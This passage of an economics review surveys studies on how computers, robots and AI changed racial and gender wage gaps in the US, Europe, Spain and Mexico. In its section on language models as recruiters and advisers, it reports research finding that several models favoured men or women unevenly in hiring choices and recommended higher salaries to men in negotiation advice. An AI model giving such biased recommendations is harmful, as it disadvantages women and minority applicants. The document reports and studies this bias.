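*Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century* (Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) tracks the tasks of Black and white men from 1900 to 2021, ranking occupations by how much physical, routine-manual and analytic work they involve. Physical work paid the least throughout the period and analytic work the most. White men had been moving out of physical work since 1900, and it took until 1960 for Black men's jobs to involve as little of it as white men's jobs had in 1900.

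Between 1940 and 1980, the gap between Black and white men in routine-manual work closed completely, and the gaps in physical and analytic work closed by more than half. Progress then stalled at about the same time as it did for wages. Gray and colleagues estimate that the racial wage gap would be about 20 percent smaller today if Black men did the same tasks as white men. Before 1970, it would have been as much as 50 percent smaller.

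They also tracked changes in individual men's tasks over ten-year periods, which neither of the other studies did. Among men who started in jobs with a lot of routine-manual work, white men were more likely to move up into analytic work and Black men to move down into physical work, both before 1940 and after 1980. In the early data, large differences remained between Black and white men who had started in the same occupation, industry and county.

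Models that treat a technology as race-neutral because it removes the same jobs for everyone leave out differences in where displaced workers go next. If a machine replaces a Black machinist and a white machinist, and the white man becomes a technician while the Black man becomes a labourer, the machine has widened the wage gap between them. The ten-year comparison probably understates this difference, because it includes only men with an occupation at both dates. After 1980, Black men were 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same initial tasks to have no occupation ten years later.

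In the journal version of their paper, Gray and colleagues (2025) conclude that shocks that displace tasks widen Black-white inequality. That is a reasonable inference, but the study does not test the effect of any particular technology. It shows that Black men fared worse after leaving routine work, whatever the reason they left.

### Where the accounts agree and what they leave open

All three studies find that Black men were underrepresented in abstract or analytic work when it became more valuable. Gray and colleagues find that routine work declined about equally for Black and white men after 1980, while Dicandia finds that it rose for Black men until 2000. They measure routine work differently. Gray and colleagues rate jobs by the dexterity and motor skills they require, while Dicandia's index measures routine content relative to abstract and manual content, so it gives high scores to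 many clerical jobs.

Black and white men now earn similar amounts for similar tasks. Gray and colleagues infer that both groups have similar financial reasons to choose a given kind of work. But Hurst and colleagues interpret equal pay for Abstract tasks as a sign of a barrier, because they think the Black men who get into those jobs are more talented than average and should earn more. Pay and employment data alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because that depends on how strongly people select occupations by talent.

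None of the studies measures machines directly, as Lerch does for robots. Hurst and colleagues infer technological change from the price of Abstract tasks, which trade or a boom in finance could also raise. Caunedo and Keller measured equipment costs and also found that technology widened the racial gap. This agreement makes it more likely that technology was a large part of why the gap stopped closing.

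Other changes could still account for some of the stall:

- **Unions and minimum wages.** Hurst and colleagues found almost the same trends in task gaps when they left out the lowest-paid tenth of men, or the most unionised industries. This shows that neither force drove Black men's choice of jobs. It does not show how much either one changed their pay, which is the part that ends up in the residual.
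- **Trade.** Dicandia stops in 2000 to avoid the surge of Chinese imports. But Japanese competition had already hurt Black employment in manufacturing in the 1970s and 1980s, according to research that Dicandia cites.
- **Incarceration.** The share of Black men in prison or jail rose from about 1 percent in 1980 to about 4 percent in 2000. The wage data leave these men out. If they would have earned 30 log points less than other Black men, including the extra 3 percent would lower Black men's average pay by about 0.9 log points, a sixth of the progress that Hurst and colleagues find after 1980.
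- **Falling participation.** Hurst and colleagues let men choose not to work, and find that this hardly affects their results because the racial gap in employment was about the same in 1960, 1980 and 2018. But their employment figures also leave out prisoners.

Dicandia argues that the absence of imprisoned men cannot explain the rise in routine work, because the rise was largest among young Black men, the group with the most men missing. This argument is weak because, if the missing men would mostly have held manual jobs, their absence would raise the share of the remaining men in routine jobs, especially among the young. The overall effect is probably small, since removing an extra 3 percent of men, all from other jobs, would raise a routine share of 20 percent to only 20.6 percent.

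### What the focus on men leaves out

Hurst and colleagues studied men because women's employment changed so much over the period. When they compared the tasks of Black and white women, they found smaller gaps but the same pattern, with the Contact gap closing while the Abstract gap did not. They did not estimate how the rising price of Abstract work affected the wage gap between Black and white women.

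The answer for men may not apply to women, whose pay has a different history. *The Three Labor Market Struggles Facing Black America*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, reports that Black men's wages have fallen relative to the overall median while Black women's have risen, though they remain well below average. Selection also works differently for women, since Black women have long been more likely than white women to have paid jobs. Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt point out that the racial gap among women can widen because white women with high earning potential enter paid work, even if neither technology nor discrimination has changed.

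White women also moved into Abstract jobs quickly. In 1960, their jobs required 0.5 standard deviations less Abstract work than those of white men of the same age and education, and by 2018 the difference was 0.2. Black women did not catch up with white women, so they may have lost ground as the price of Abstract work rose, just as Black men did.

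## Did computers and robots narrow the gender wage gap?

Robots slightly narrowed the US gender wage gap, mainly by lowering men's pay. The effect of computers is less clear. They replaced much of the clerical work that women did, and many women moved into better-paid professional work, but some estimates suggest that men's pay in computerised work grew faster than women's. In Europe, one large study finds that robots widened the gap, while a Spanish study finds that automation hardly changed it.

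Most of these studies compare places or industries that adopted many machines with those that adopted few. A simple comparison could mislead, because firms may buy robots where wages are already rising. Economists therefore use an instrument, a variable that predicts where machines go but has no other connection with local pay. For example, robot use in European car plants helps predict which American towns get robots, but conditions in those towns have little influence on robot use in Europe.

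### Women left routine work for better jobs

In 1980, 44 percent of employed American women and 26 percent of employed men worked in the most routine third of jobs. In *Automation and Gender*, Cortés, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared 722 local labour markets between 1980 and 2017, reasoning that computers would change work most in places with many routine jobs. A place's job mix could also reflect other local traits, such as attitudes to working women, so they used only the part of the mix that its 1950 industries predicted.

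The share of workers in routine jobs ranged from about 20 to 40 percent across places. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a 10-point higher share at the start of a decade on what people aged 25 to 64 did by the end of it.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical jobs | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Clerical and retail jobs | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Production, craft and machine operation | −4.0 | −1.6 |
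| Services | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Transport, construction, repair and farming | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Not working | +1.1 | +1.9 |

Men left factories, and about as many went into driving, building and similar work as into the professions. Women left offices and shops, mostly for the professions. More men and women also stopped working, with no statistically significant difference between the sexes.

Men's and women's jobs became more alike as a result. Cortés and colleagues measured this with a segregation index, the share of women (or men) who would have to change occupation for the two groups to hold the same mix of jobs. The index fell by 1 point more per decade in a highly exposed place (at the 80th percentile) than in a less exposed one (at the 20th), a large difference given that the average fall was 1.9 points. Highly exposed places did not desegregate faster between 1950 and 1980, before computers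 spread, which supports the claim that computers were the cause.

The gender gap in hourly pay also narrowed more in exposed places between 1980 and 2017. The estimated difference between places at the 80th and 20th percentiles of exposure is about 3 log points. This estimate compares men and women with the same education, so it leaves out any gain from women's college completion growing faster than men's, which it did by a wider margin in exposed places.

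Cortés and colleagues suggest that computers raised the value of work that combines analysis with social skills, in which women have an advantage on average. Women in exposed places moved into jobs that need both kinds of skill more than men did. College may also take less effort and money for women, since girls get better grades than boys.

### Robots lowered men's pay more than women's

Most robots are in factories that employ mainly men. *Robots, computers, and the gender wage gap* (Ge and Zhou, 2020) reports that the American car industry had 129 robots per thousand workers in 2015, compared with 2 in the economy as a whole. The industries that used the most robots employed 6.0 percent of working men and 2.4 percent of working women.

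Lerch (2023), in *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets*, used European robot adoption as an instrument and compared the same 722 places between 1993 and 2014. One more robot per thousand workers had these effects:

| | Men | Women | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group in work, percentage points | −2.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Average pay, percent | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.1 |

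The gender wage gap therefore narrowed by about 0.35 log points per robot, almost the same as Ge and Zhou's estimate of 0.3 for 1990 to 2015. Lerch describes the effect as 0.348 percent, but it is a change in the difference between men's and women's log pay, not a percentage of the gap.

The effect of robots is small, and Lerch's estimate of it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The number of robots rose by about 1.6 per thousand workers over the period, which implies that they narrowed the gap by about half a log point. By Ge and Zhou's measure, the whole gap fell from 26 to 16 log points between 1990 and 2015. Robots narrowed the gap because men lost more than women, and no group of women gained.

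Robots also reduce employment in workplaces that don't use them. When a factory lays people off, they spend less in local shops and restaurants, which then need fewer staff. About half of men's job losses and almost nine-tenths of women's were outside manufacturing. In *The uneven labor market impact of industrial robots* (2025), a summary by the American Economic Association, Lerch says that most of the difference between groups also arose outside manufacturing. Lerch's 2023 figures support this for race but not for gender. About three-quarters of the narrowing of the gender gap in employment came from the factories with the most robots, while shops and services cut men's and women's jobs at similar rates.

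### Why robots narrowed the racial wage gap

Robots reduced employment more for non-white workers than for white workers, but the wage gap between the two groups narrowed by about 1.3 log points per robot, an estimate that is also significant only at the 10 percent level. The published version of Lerch's study, *From Blue- to Steel-Collar Jobs* (2025), estimates that total employment losses between 1993 and 2014 were 1.8 percentage points for white workers and 4.5 for non-white workers. The losses were largest for Hispanic and Black workers.

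Lerch's explanation is that displaced white workers took worse jobs, while displaced non-white workers more often left the labour force. Suppose a town has ten white and ten Black workers. In each group, three earn $15 an hour, four earn $20 and three earn $25, so both groups average $20. Robots then replace two of the $20 workers in each group. The two white workers find jobs at $15, and the white average falls to $19. The two Black workers find no work, and the average for the eight who still have jobs stays at $20. In wage data, Black workers now earn about 5 percent more on average than white workers, although the Black workers lost more pay in total.

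This account is plausible, but it is untested because Lerch does not follow individual workers. It fits Gray and colleagues' finding that Black men were more likely than white men who started with the same tasks to have no occupation ten years later.

About four-fifths of the widening in the racial employment gap came from outside manufacturing, mostly from services. In the factories that used the most robots, the rates at which white and non-white workers lost jobs did not differ significantly. Displaced white workers may have had more of the skills that service employers wanted, or employers may have preferred to hire them because they were white. Lerch says local data cannot separate the two explanations, so robots may have widened the employment gap through discrimination outside manufacturing, even if they displaced white and non-white factory workers at the same rate.

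### Did computers do the opposite of robots?

Ge and Zhou found that computers, unlike robots, widened the gender gap. An extra $1,000 of computing equipment per worker widened it by 4.1 log points, because women's pay fell more than men's. Computing equipment grew from about $60 to $1,630 per worker between 1990 and 2015. If the estimate held for the whole country, computers would have widened the gap by over 6 log points, about 12 times as much as robots narrowed it.

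This seems to contradict the finding that the gap narrowed more in places with many routine jobs. Part of the difference comes from how the studies classify jobs. Ge and Zhou score jobs by "brain" and "brawn" skills, and secretaries rank at the 88th percentile for brain skills. Computers that replace secretaries therefore appear to replace brain work, in which women specialise. Cortés and colleagues classify most clerical work as routine and conclude that computers replaced routine work, but both studies imply that computers left secretaries worse off.

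The pay gap widened in one study and narrowed in the other, and a difference in labels cannot explain this. The studies define exposure differently, so they pick out different places. Ge and Zhou measure how much computing equipment each industry owns, which makes New York, with its banks, and the oil areas of Texas and Louisiana highly exposed. Cortés and colleagues count routine jobs. Their period also includes the 1980s, when personal computers first spread and women's relative pay rose sharply.

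Ge and Zhou's estimate for computers is less convincing than their estimate for robots. Their instrument is each industry's initial amount of computing equipment, which was highest in finance and oil refining. If men's pay in finance rose after 1990 for any other reason, such as a stock market boom, their estimate would include that rise as an effect of computers. Paul Beaudry and Ethan Lewis, cited by Cortés and colleagues, found that the gender gap narrowed more in American cities that adopted personal computers quickly.

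### Robots and pay in Europe

Aksoy, Özcan and Philipp (2020), in *Robots and the Gender Pay Gap in Europe*, linked robot numbers to the earnings of 28 million workers in 20 countries in 2006, 2010 and 2014. They compared men and women in the same country, industry, age band, broad occupation and firm size. Within these groups, women's median monthly earnings were 11 percent below men's on average, after adjusting for part-time work. A 10 percent increase in "robotization" widened the gap by 1.8 percent.

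Robotization here means the number of robots an industry added per 10,000 workers over four years. A 10 percent increase in robotization would mean adding 10.6 robots per 10,000 workers instead of the average 9.6. The 1.8 percent increase is relative to the size of the gap, so an 11 percent gap would become about 11.2 percent.

Robots raised earnings for both men and women in these data, but they raised men's more, especially in medium- and high-skilled jobs. The gap widened mainly in countries where gender inequality was already high. In countries with low inequality, robots raised both men's and women's earnings without significantly changing the gap. Because the comparison is within broad occupations, the gains must have differed among people in the same category. For example, a robot engineer and a personnel officer both count as professionals, and the engineer is more likely to be a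 man.

The causal claim is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Aksoy and colleagues relate the size of the gap to the growth in robots without controlling for permanent differences between industries. If car makers already paid men more than women in the same occupation before they bought robots, the method would count this old difference as an effect of robots. Their instrument, the share of each industry's work in 1980 that robots could later do, does not solve the problem, since it also differs by industry. With the instrument, the estimated effect is five times as large as in a simple regression and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

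Albinowski and Lewandowski (*The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes*, 2022) used the same European pay survey for 14 countries between 2010 and 2018. But they related changes in each group's employment share and relative pay to changes in technology, which removes permanent differences between industries. They found that technology mostly changed who worked in an industry and had little effect on relative pay. Computers, software and communications equipment raised the employment shares of women aged 20 to 49 and lowered those of women over 60 and men aged 30 to 59. Robots lowered the share of men aged 20 to 49, particularly in routine manual jobs.

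*New technologies and the rise of wage inequality* (Sebastian, Salas-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automation had almost no effect on Spain's gender wage gap between 2000 and 2019. The paper estimated how much automation changed the pay of groups defined by age, gender, education and region, then removed this effect from each group's pay. Without it, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would have been 21.5 percent lower, and the pay advantage of highly educated workers would have been about 43 percent smaller.

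Automation may still have affected Spanish women, because gains and losses among them can cancel out in the average. Women with medium or high education often gained or were unaffected, while young people with little education lost the most. The measure also assumes that a job in Spain is as exposed to automation as the same job in the United States.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Technology and place | Who is compared | Effect on the gender pay gap |
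|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés and colleagues | Computers, US | Local areas | Narrowed by about 3 log points more in highly exposed areas |
| Lerch | Robots, US | Local areas | Narrowed by 0.35 log points per robot per thousand workers |
| Ge and Zhou | Robots, US | Local areas | Narrowed by 0.3 log points per robot per thousand workers |
| Ge and Zhou | Computers, US | Local areas | Widened by 4.1 log points per $1,000 of equipment per worker |
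| Aksoy and colleagues | Robots, 20 European countries | Men and women in similar jobs | Widened by 1.8 percent of the gap for 10 percent more robotization |
| Albinowski and Lewandowski | Robots and computers, 14 European countries | Groups within industries | Little change in relative pay |
| Sebastian and colleagues | Automation, Spain | Groups of workers nationwide | Hardly changed |

Some of the disagreement comes from which jobs each technology replaces. Robots mostly replace men's work and computers mostly replace women's, so a study that combines the two, as the Spanish one does, may find that their effects on the gap cancel out.

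The difference between the American and European results for robots probably has more to do with which workers are compared. Suppose a town has 12 working men, ten welders at $25 an hour and two technicians at $30, and 12 working women, two technicians at $30 and ten shop assistants at $18. Robots replace four welders, who take warehouse jobs at $18, and the factory then raises technicians' pay to $33 for men and $31 for women. A $2 gap opens between male and female technicians, who had earned the same. Across the town, the gender gap in average pay shrinks from $5.83 to $3.83, because men's average falls from $25.83 to $24.00 and women's rises from $20.00 to $20.17.

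Aksoy and colleagues measure something close to the gender wage gap among technicians. Their data exclude most service industries, so a welder who leaves for a warehouse drops out. Lerch's study and Ge and Zhou's measure the gap across the town, including workers at the warehouse and at the shops that lose customers. Both findings could therefore be right, even for the same factory.

A country's starting gender wage gap matters too, but it cannot explain why robots widened the gap in Europe and narrowed it in the United States, where it is large. High inequality in the European data may instead be a sign that few women held the technical jobs that gained from robots.

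### Better jobs for women, bigger raises for men

*Eight Decades of Changes in Occupational Tasks* (Nedelkoska, Gadgin Matha and colleagues, 2021) estimates that computerization has widened the gender wage gap in the United States by a net 2.5 percentage points since the 1970s. By its estimates, computerization narrowed the gap by 3.3 points by drawing women into better-paid occupations, but widened it by 5.8 points because pay rose more for men than for women as occupations became computerized. The paper used a language model to turn official job descriptions going back to 1939 into data on what workers in 585 occupational groups did, including how likely they were to use a computer.

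The two effects have a common cause, which an invented example makes clear. Suppose that half of men and a fifth of women are analysts, and everyone else is a clerk. Analysts have a log wage of 3.40 and clerks 3.00, with no difference between men and women in the same job. Computers then raise the demand for analysts, and the share of women who are analysts doubles to 40 percent. The gap depends on what happens to analysts' pay:

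| | Men's average log pay | Women's average log pay | Gap in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before computers | 3.20 | 3.08 | 12 |
| Women move, pay stays the same | 3.20 | 3.16 | 4 |
| Women move, all analysts gain 20 points | 3.30 | 3.24 | 6 |
| Women move, male analysts gain 20 points and female analysts 10 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 10 |

The higher pay that attracts women to analysis also goes to existing analysts, most of whom are men, so even an equal raise offsets some of the narrowing from women moving into these jobs. If male analysts gained 30 points and female analysts 10, the gap would widen to 15 points, even though twice as many women as before worked as analysts.

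Women's moves can themselves hold down women's pay if employers do not treat men's and women's work as interchangeable. Bhalotra, Fernández and Wang (2022), in *The Distribution of the Gender Wage Gap*, built a model of the Mexican labour market that allows for this. It measures how easily firms replace men with women, or the reverse, by an elasticity of substitution ε. When more women enter a kind of work,

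change in women's relative pay = shift in demand towards women − (1/ε) × change in women's relative labour

with every change in logs. Bhalotra and colleagues estimate that ε is 2.94 in analytical work, 1.28 in routine work and 1.09 in manual work. If demand does not change and the amount of women's labour rises by 10 percent relative to men's, women's relative pay falls by about 3 percent in analytical work, 7 percent in routine work and 8 percent in manual work. Women who enter the professions therefore depress one another's pay much less than women who enter factories or cleaning.

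In Mexico, the share of women aged 25 to 55 in the labour force rose from about 40 to 60 percent between 1990 and 2013. The gender wage gap narrowed by 18 percentage points at the 95th percentile of wages and widened by more than 30 points at the 5th, changes that an average for all women would have hidden. Demand shifted towards women at every skill level, and most of all towards graduates. At the bottom, the shift was too small to offset the effect on wages of so many women entering the labour force.

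Hsieh and colleagues, by contrast, treat men's and women's labour as perfect substitutes, so women who enter an occupation lower its unit wage equally for everyone. In such a model, women entering an occupation cannot by itself widen the gender wage gap within it.

Men may not gain more from computerised work. Cortés and colleagues found that pay for jobs needing both mathematical and social skills rose more in exposed places than in less exposed ones, by about 8 log points for women and 7 for men. Nedelkoska and colleagues compared occupations across the whole country, so their results could reflect other reasons for men's faster pay growth in occupations that use computers, such as a growing premium for long hours.

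Models of the whole economy give conflicting results for similar reasons. Burstein and colleagues, who found that computers narrowed the gap, assumed that computers raised men's and women's productivity equally, which rules out bigger raises for men from that source. Caunedo and Keller found that cheaper equipment widened the gap, mainly because the equipment raised unit wages in occupations where women faced high barriers.

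### What the comparisons leave out

All these estimates show what technology did given the barriers that women faced at the time. Cortés and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a model in which a barrier τ reduces what women earn in skilled work. Computers lower the pay for routine work and raise the pay for skilled work, and τ stays fixed. People go to college, and on to skilled work, if the extra pay exceeds the cost. In a simplified version, cheaper computers move more women than men out of routine work in the more exposed places if

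[(1 − τ) / μ] × women's average social skill > men's average social skill

where μ is the cost of college for women relative to men. In one of the paper's illustrations, μ is 0.7, women's average social skill is 1.1, men's is 1 and τ is 20 percent. The left side is then 1.26, so women move more. With no barrier it would be 1.57. If τ were above 36 percent, it would fall below 1, and the same computers would move more men than women.

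The regressions don't provide any of these numbers. They show that women moved more, which in this model implies that the barrier was low enough, but they can't show how women would have responded without it. Estimating that response requires a model that gives τ a value, which in turn requires more assumptions.

Falling barriers could also be mistaken for an effect of technology. The comparisons remove changes that affected the whole country equally, such as a federal law against discrimination. But if employers in places with many clerical jobs also became fairer to women faster than employers elsewhere, the method would attribute the effect of that fairer treatment to computers. Cortés and colleagues controlled for state-level surveys of attitudes to women's roles, and their results barely changed. This check addresses public attitudes better than it addresses how employers treated women.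 Bhalotra and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in demand towards women in the Mexican model may likewise include both automation and declining discrimination.

Because the comparison between places removes national changes, it would also miss the effect if computers made goods cheaper everywhere or raised the demand for professionals in every city. Multiplying a local estimate by the national growth in robots or computers, as in the calculations above for Lerch and for Ge and Zhou, therefore gives only a rough idea of the national effect.

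The estimates also do not show why men and women held different jobs when firms adopted the machines. Lerch explains the effect of robots with a Roy model in which men are stronger and therefore take more physical work, and no barrier keeps women out of factories. But the estimates would look the same if car makers had refused to hire women, because women would then have had few welding jobs to lose.

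## Do penalties and barriers stay the same when technology changes?

The counterfactuals that isolate technology hold the wage penalty and the non-pecuniary barrier fixed, but technology can change both. In the earlier example with two occupations, automation widened the gender wage gap by 4.5 log points when the penalty in abstract work stayed at 20 percent. If automation also changes the penalty, the result is very different:

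| Penalty in abstract work after automation | Change in the gender wage gap, log points |
|---|---|
| 15% | +0.9 |
| 20% (frozen) | +4.5 |
| 25% | +8.2 |

An estimate of how much automation widens the wage gap that holds barriers fixed is too high if technology lowers the wage penalty and too low if technology raises it. There is evidence for both effects.

### How pharmacists became interchangeable

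In 1970, the median woman working full-time as a pharmacist in the United States earned 66 percent as much as the median man. By 2010, the figure was 92 percent. Goldin and Katz (2016), in *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, attribute much of the increase to changes in technology and in the organisation of drugstores that made one pharmacist a good substitute for another.

More than a third of pharmacists owned their business in 1970. Customers relied on a particular pharmacist, who knew their prescriptions and sometimes mixed the medicine. Drug companies then took over the mixing, computers recorded each customer's prescriptions, and chains replaced most independent shops. Two pharmacists who each work 20 hours can now do the job of one who works 40, so a chain has little reason to pay them less per hour.

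Around 1980, part-time pharmacists earned about 14 log points less per hour than full-time ones, the same penalty as for other workers paid by the hour. By the 2000s, the penalty for pharmacists had almost disappeared. Between 1970 and 2010, the gap in annual earnings between male and female pharmacists who worked the same hours fell from 34 to 7 log points. The gap between mothers and fathers fell even more, from about 47 log points to 8.

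The part-time penalty applied to men too, but more women worked part-time. In a Roy model that compares men's and women's pay, some of it would therefore appear as a wage penalty on women, and its decline would look like fairer treatment. An economist who held that wage penalty at its 1970 level in the model would underestimate how much technology narrowed the gap.

Technology probably did not cause the whole 27-point fall. Goldin and Katz follow a single occupation, and employers' treatment of women was changing at the same time. The evidence on part-time pay is more specific, although the 1980 sample has only 238 pharmacists. Computers alone can't be the explanation either, because they spread through most graduate jobs, yet the part-time penalty for other graduates rose from 10 to 14 log points over the same period. Law and finance still pay disproportionately more for long hours.

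The change also came with worse working conditions for pharmacists. In 2004, men employed by chains filled 165 prescriptions a day, compared with 125 for men employed by independent pharmacies, where job satisfaction was highest.

### When jobs become harder to screen for

Software that takes over routine tasks leaves people with work that requires analysis and dealing with others. Employers find it harder to verify who is good at this work, which gives them more room to discriminate.

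In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They randomly assigned names that signaled gender and race, then counted callbacks (replies showing interest in the applicant). In management jobs, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men got 18 to 28 percent fewer callbacks than white men. The gap between Black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 points in office and administrative work. Across all jobs, gaps were largest where the work was analytical and interpersonal, with little routine.

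Braun and colleagues explain this with a model in which an employer gives weight E to a subjective impression of an applicant and weight 1 − E to verifiable evidence, such as a test or certificate. Impressions are noisier for minority applicants, so the employer's overall assessment of them is noisier too:

extra variance = E² × B × Δ

B is the noise in the employer's impressions of majority applicants, and Δ is the proportion by which the noise is greater for the minority group. If the weight on impressions doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the extra variance quadruples. Because employers call back only applicants who clear a high bar, noisier assessments lead to fewer callbacks. The model assumes that employers do not give noisier impressions less weight. Employers in Dicandia's model do, which would weaken or even reverse this prediction.

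To test the model, Braun and colleagues randomly gave some applicants a sales internship or skills in programming and data analysis. In jobs with little room for judgment, these credentials narrowed the callback gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points, enough to close the roughly 2-point gap there. They did not narrow the gap in jobs with a lot of room for judgment.

The effect of the credentials is causal because Braun and colleagues assigned them at random. The difference between kinds of job could have other causes, such as pay or the type of firm. In an earlier audit of 108 large employers, Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant link between racial gaps and tasks once they compared jobs within the same firm.

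A frozen-barrier model accounts for workers who move from routine occupations to others with higher barriers, but it misses changes in barriers within an occupation. Suppose software takes over a bank teller's cash counting and leaves only loan sales. If the bank then chooses tellers by impression, the barrier to the job rises, and the model understates how much the software widened the gap. If technology instead makes ability easier to verify, for example through cheap online tests, the model overstates the widening. Callback gaps were smaller in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, certificates or background checks.

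### Language models as recruiters and advisers

Some employers now use language models to choose whom to interview. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six models that anyone can download 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, they asked the model to choose between equally qualified candidates called Mr. X and Ms. X. The share of choices favoring the woman ranged from 1.4 percent for Ministral to 87.3 percent for Gemma. Llama-3.1 chose the woman in 41 percent of cases by default, but in 11 percent when told to be disagreeable and over 95 percent when told to be open to new experiences.

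A model that chooses women half of the time can still choose them mostly for badly paid jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested this by adjusting each model until it chose women for half of the jobs. Most models then chose women for jobs with lower advertised pay. The gap ranged from 9 log points (Llama-3.1) to 84 log points (Ministral), and the latter means 57 percent less pay. Llama-3 was the exception and chose women for jobs that paid 15 log points more.

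These figures don't show whether language models raise or lower the barriers women face, because no human recruiters judged the same advertisements. The models were also small and dated from 2024, and employers usually choose between CVs, not between a "Mr." and a "Ms." But the range suggests the effect depends heavily on which model an employer uses. In Becker's theory, workers can avoid prejudiced employers by going to fairer ones. That becomes harder if many employers use the same biased model.

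Language models may also affect what applicants ask for. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four models with 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The requests differed in the candidate's name and pronouns but not in qualifications. All four models suggested higher salaries for men. The difference was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

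The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate for. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. These differences closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a family's carer and which suit its breadwinner.

If women follow this advice, their pay will fall relative to men's, and an estimate that holds barriers fixed will understate how much AI widened the gap. Women would also end up with more amenities, which an economist could wrongly attribute to their own tastes. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice.

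### When AI lowers entry requirements

AI may let people do jobs for which they previously lacked the training. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model this by assuming that workers can enter an occupation only if their expertise meets the average training time its tasks require. AI changes this average by taking over some tasks and making others easier.

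Suppose a job has three equally important tasks that take 12, 4 and 2 months to learn, and its training requirement is the average, 6 months. If AI takes over only the 2-month task, the requirement rises to 8 months because the harder tasks remain. If AI also cuts the training time for the 12-month task to 4 months, the requirement falls to 4 months.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model, GPT-5.2, to rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without AI help. In the average occupation, AI raised the share of the workforce qualified for the job by 11 percentage points. The rise was almost 30 points for university teaching assistants and close to zero for aerospace engineers, although AI could automate a similar share of tasks in both jobs. For teaching assistants, AI automates difficult tasks such as grading, but for engineers it mostly automates easier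 ones such as record keeping.

Easier entry lowers an occupation's wage, while higher productivity raises it:

change in log wage ≈ [(σ − 1) × time saved − entrants] / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between occupations, which Hosseini and Lichtinger set at 5, and ε measures how strongly the number of workers responds to pay. Entrants is the number of newly qualified workers who take up the job, divided by the number already in it. If AI saves 10 percent of working time, wages rise unless entrants equal at least 40 percent of the existing workers.

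They then calculated how AI would change the variance of log wages between occupations, a measure of inequality:

| What AI changes | Variance of log wages |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.201 |
| Entry requirements only | 0.187 |
| Productivity only | 0.253 |
| Both | 0.230 |

AI raises the variance by 0.052 if entry requirements stay fixed and by 0.029 if they change too, so holding them fixed overstates the increase by about 80 percent. The reduction from changing requirements would take time to appear. In a version of the model where workers must retrain to change occupation, easier retraining alone lowers the variance by 8.7 percent, and 80 percent of that decline happens within nine years.

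The ratings are the weakest part of the calculation, because they are a language model's guesses about what AI can do. Some requirements are also legal, so a lawyer still needs a licence even though AI may make legal work easier to learn. But there is some direct evidence that AI lowers entry requirements. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research by de Souza on Brazil, where AI used in production raised the employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do more complex tasks.

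Their results concern inequality between occupations, not between groups, but lower requirements should matter most to groups that found training hardest to get. In the model of Hsieh and colleagues, the composite barrier for white women in law and medicine in 1960 was about 10, split evenly between a wage penalty and a barrier to education. If technology had halved the contribution of education to skill, the composite would have fallen to about 5.6 without any change in how employers or colleges treated women. An estimate that holds the barriers fixed would therefore understate how much technology narrowed the gap. AI that takes over only the easy tasks would raise the composite barrier instead.

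### When newcomers change who wants the job

Technology can also change a barrier by changing who works in an occupation, if people dislike being in a small minority at work. In the simplest version of Henry and Sidorov's model of this dislike, the share of women who choose an occupation is

women's share = W − [γ_w / (1 − γ_w − γ_m)] × (M − W)

W and M are the shares of women and men who would choose the occupation on pay alone. γ_w and γ_m measure how much each group dislikes being in the minority, relative to how much the occupation's pay advantage varies between people. If the formula gives a number below zero, no women enter.

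Take a trade that half of men would choose on pay alone, and suppose that γ_w is 0.6 and γ_m is 0.1. Machines then take over the heavy lifting, which raises the pay women could earn there:

| Women who would choose the trade on pay alone | Women who actually choose it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |

The first improvement has no effect, and each later one has a larger effect than the change in pay alone would suggest. A model that held the barrier at its level when the trade had no women would predict that none ever enter. The same process works in reverse when technology drives women out, so holding the barrier fixed understates how much technology changes the mix of workers in either direction.

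Under other assumptions, the same pay and technology can lead to several stable outcomes, and a small push can tip an occupation from one to another. In one of Henry and Sidorov's simulations, 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men would choose a sector if only pay mattered, but the sector could still remain entirely male. Reserving 10 percent of the places in each sector for each group is enough to move it to a stable mix. A technology that brought in women for a few years could have the same lasting effect. Henry and Sidorov suggest tipping as one explanation for rapid changes in the gender mix of bankers and insurance agents, but they do not estimate the model.

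Holding this kind of barrier fixed when it actually changes distorts the wage gap less than it distorts head counts and satisfaction. In the two-occupation example, if z rises from 0.75 to 0.85 after automation, the share of women in abstract work is 51 percent, compared with 45 percent if z stays at 0.75. The satisfaction gap is 6 log points smaller, but the wage gap is only 0.7 log points smaller, because women get less extra pay for putting up with the barrier.

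### How to measure the response

To find out how barriers respond to technology, economists need to measure the barriers themselves before and after the technology arrives. The 2016–17 audit is a useful baseline because it predates employers' use of modern language models. Researchers could repeat it with employers that have adopted AI screening and with similar ones that haven't, then compare how the callback gaps changed. They would need large samples, because even with 36,880 applications in each round, a change in the gap of less than about one percentage point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

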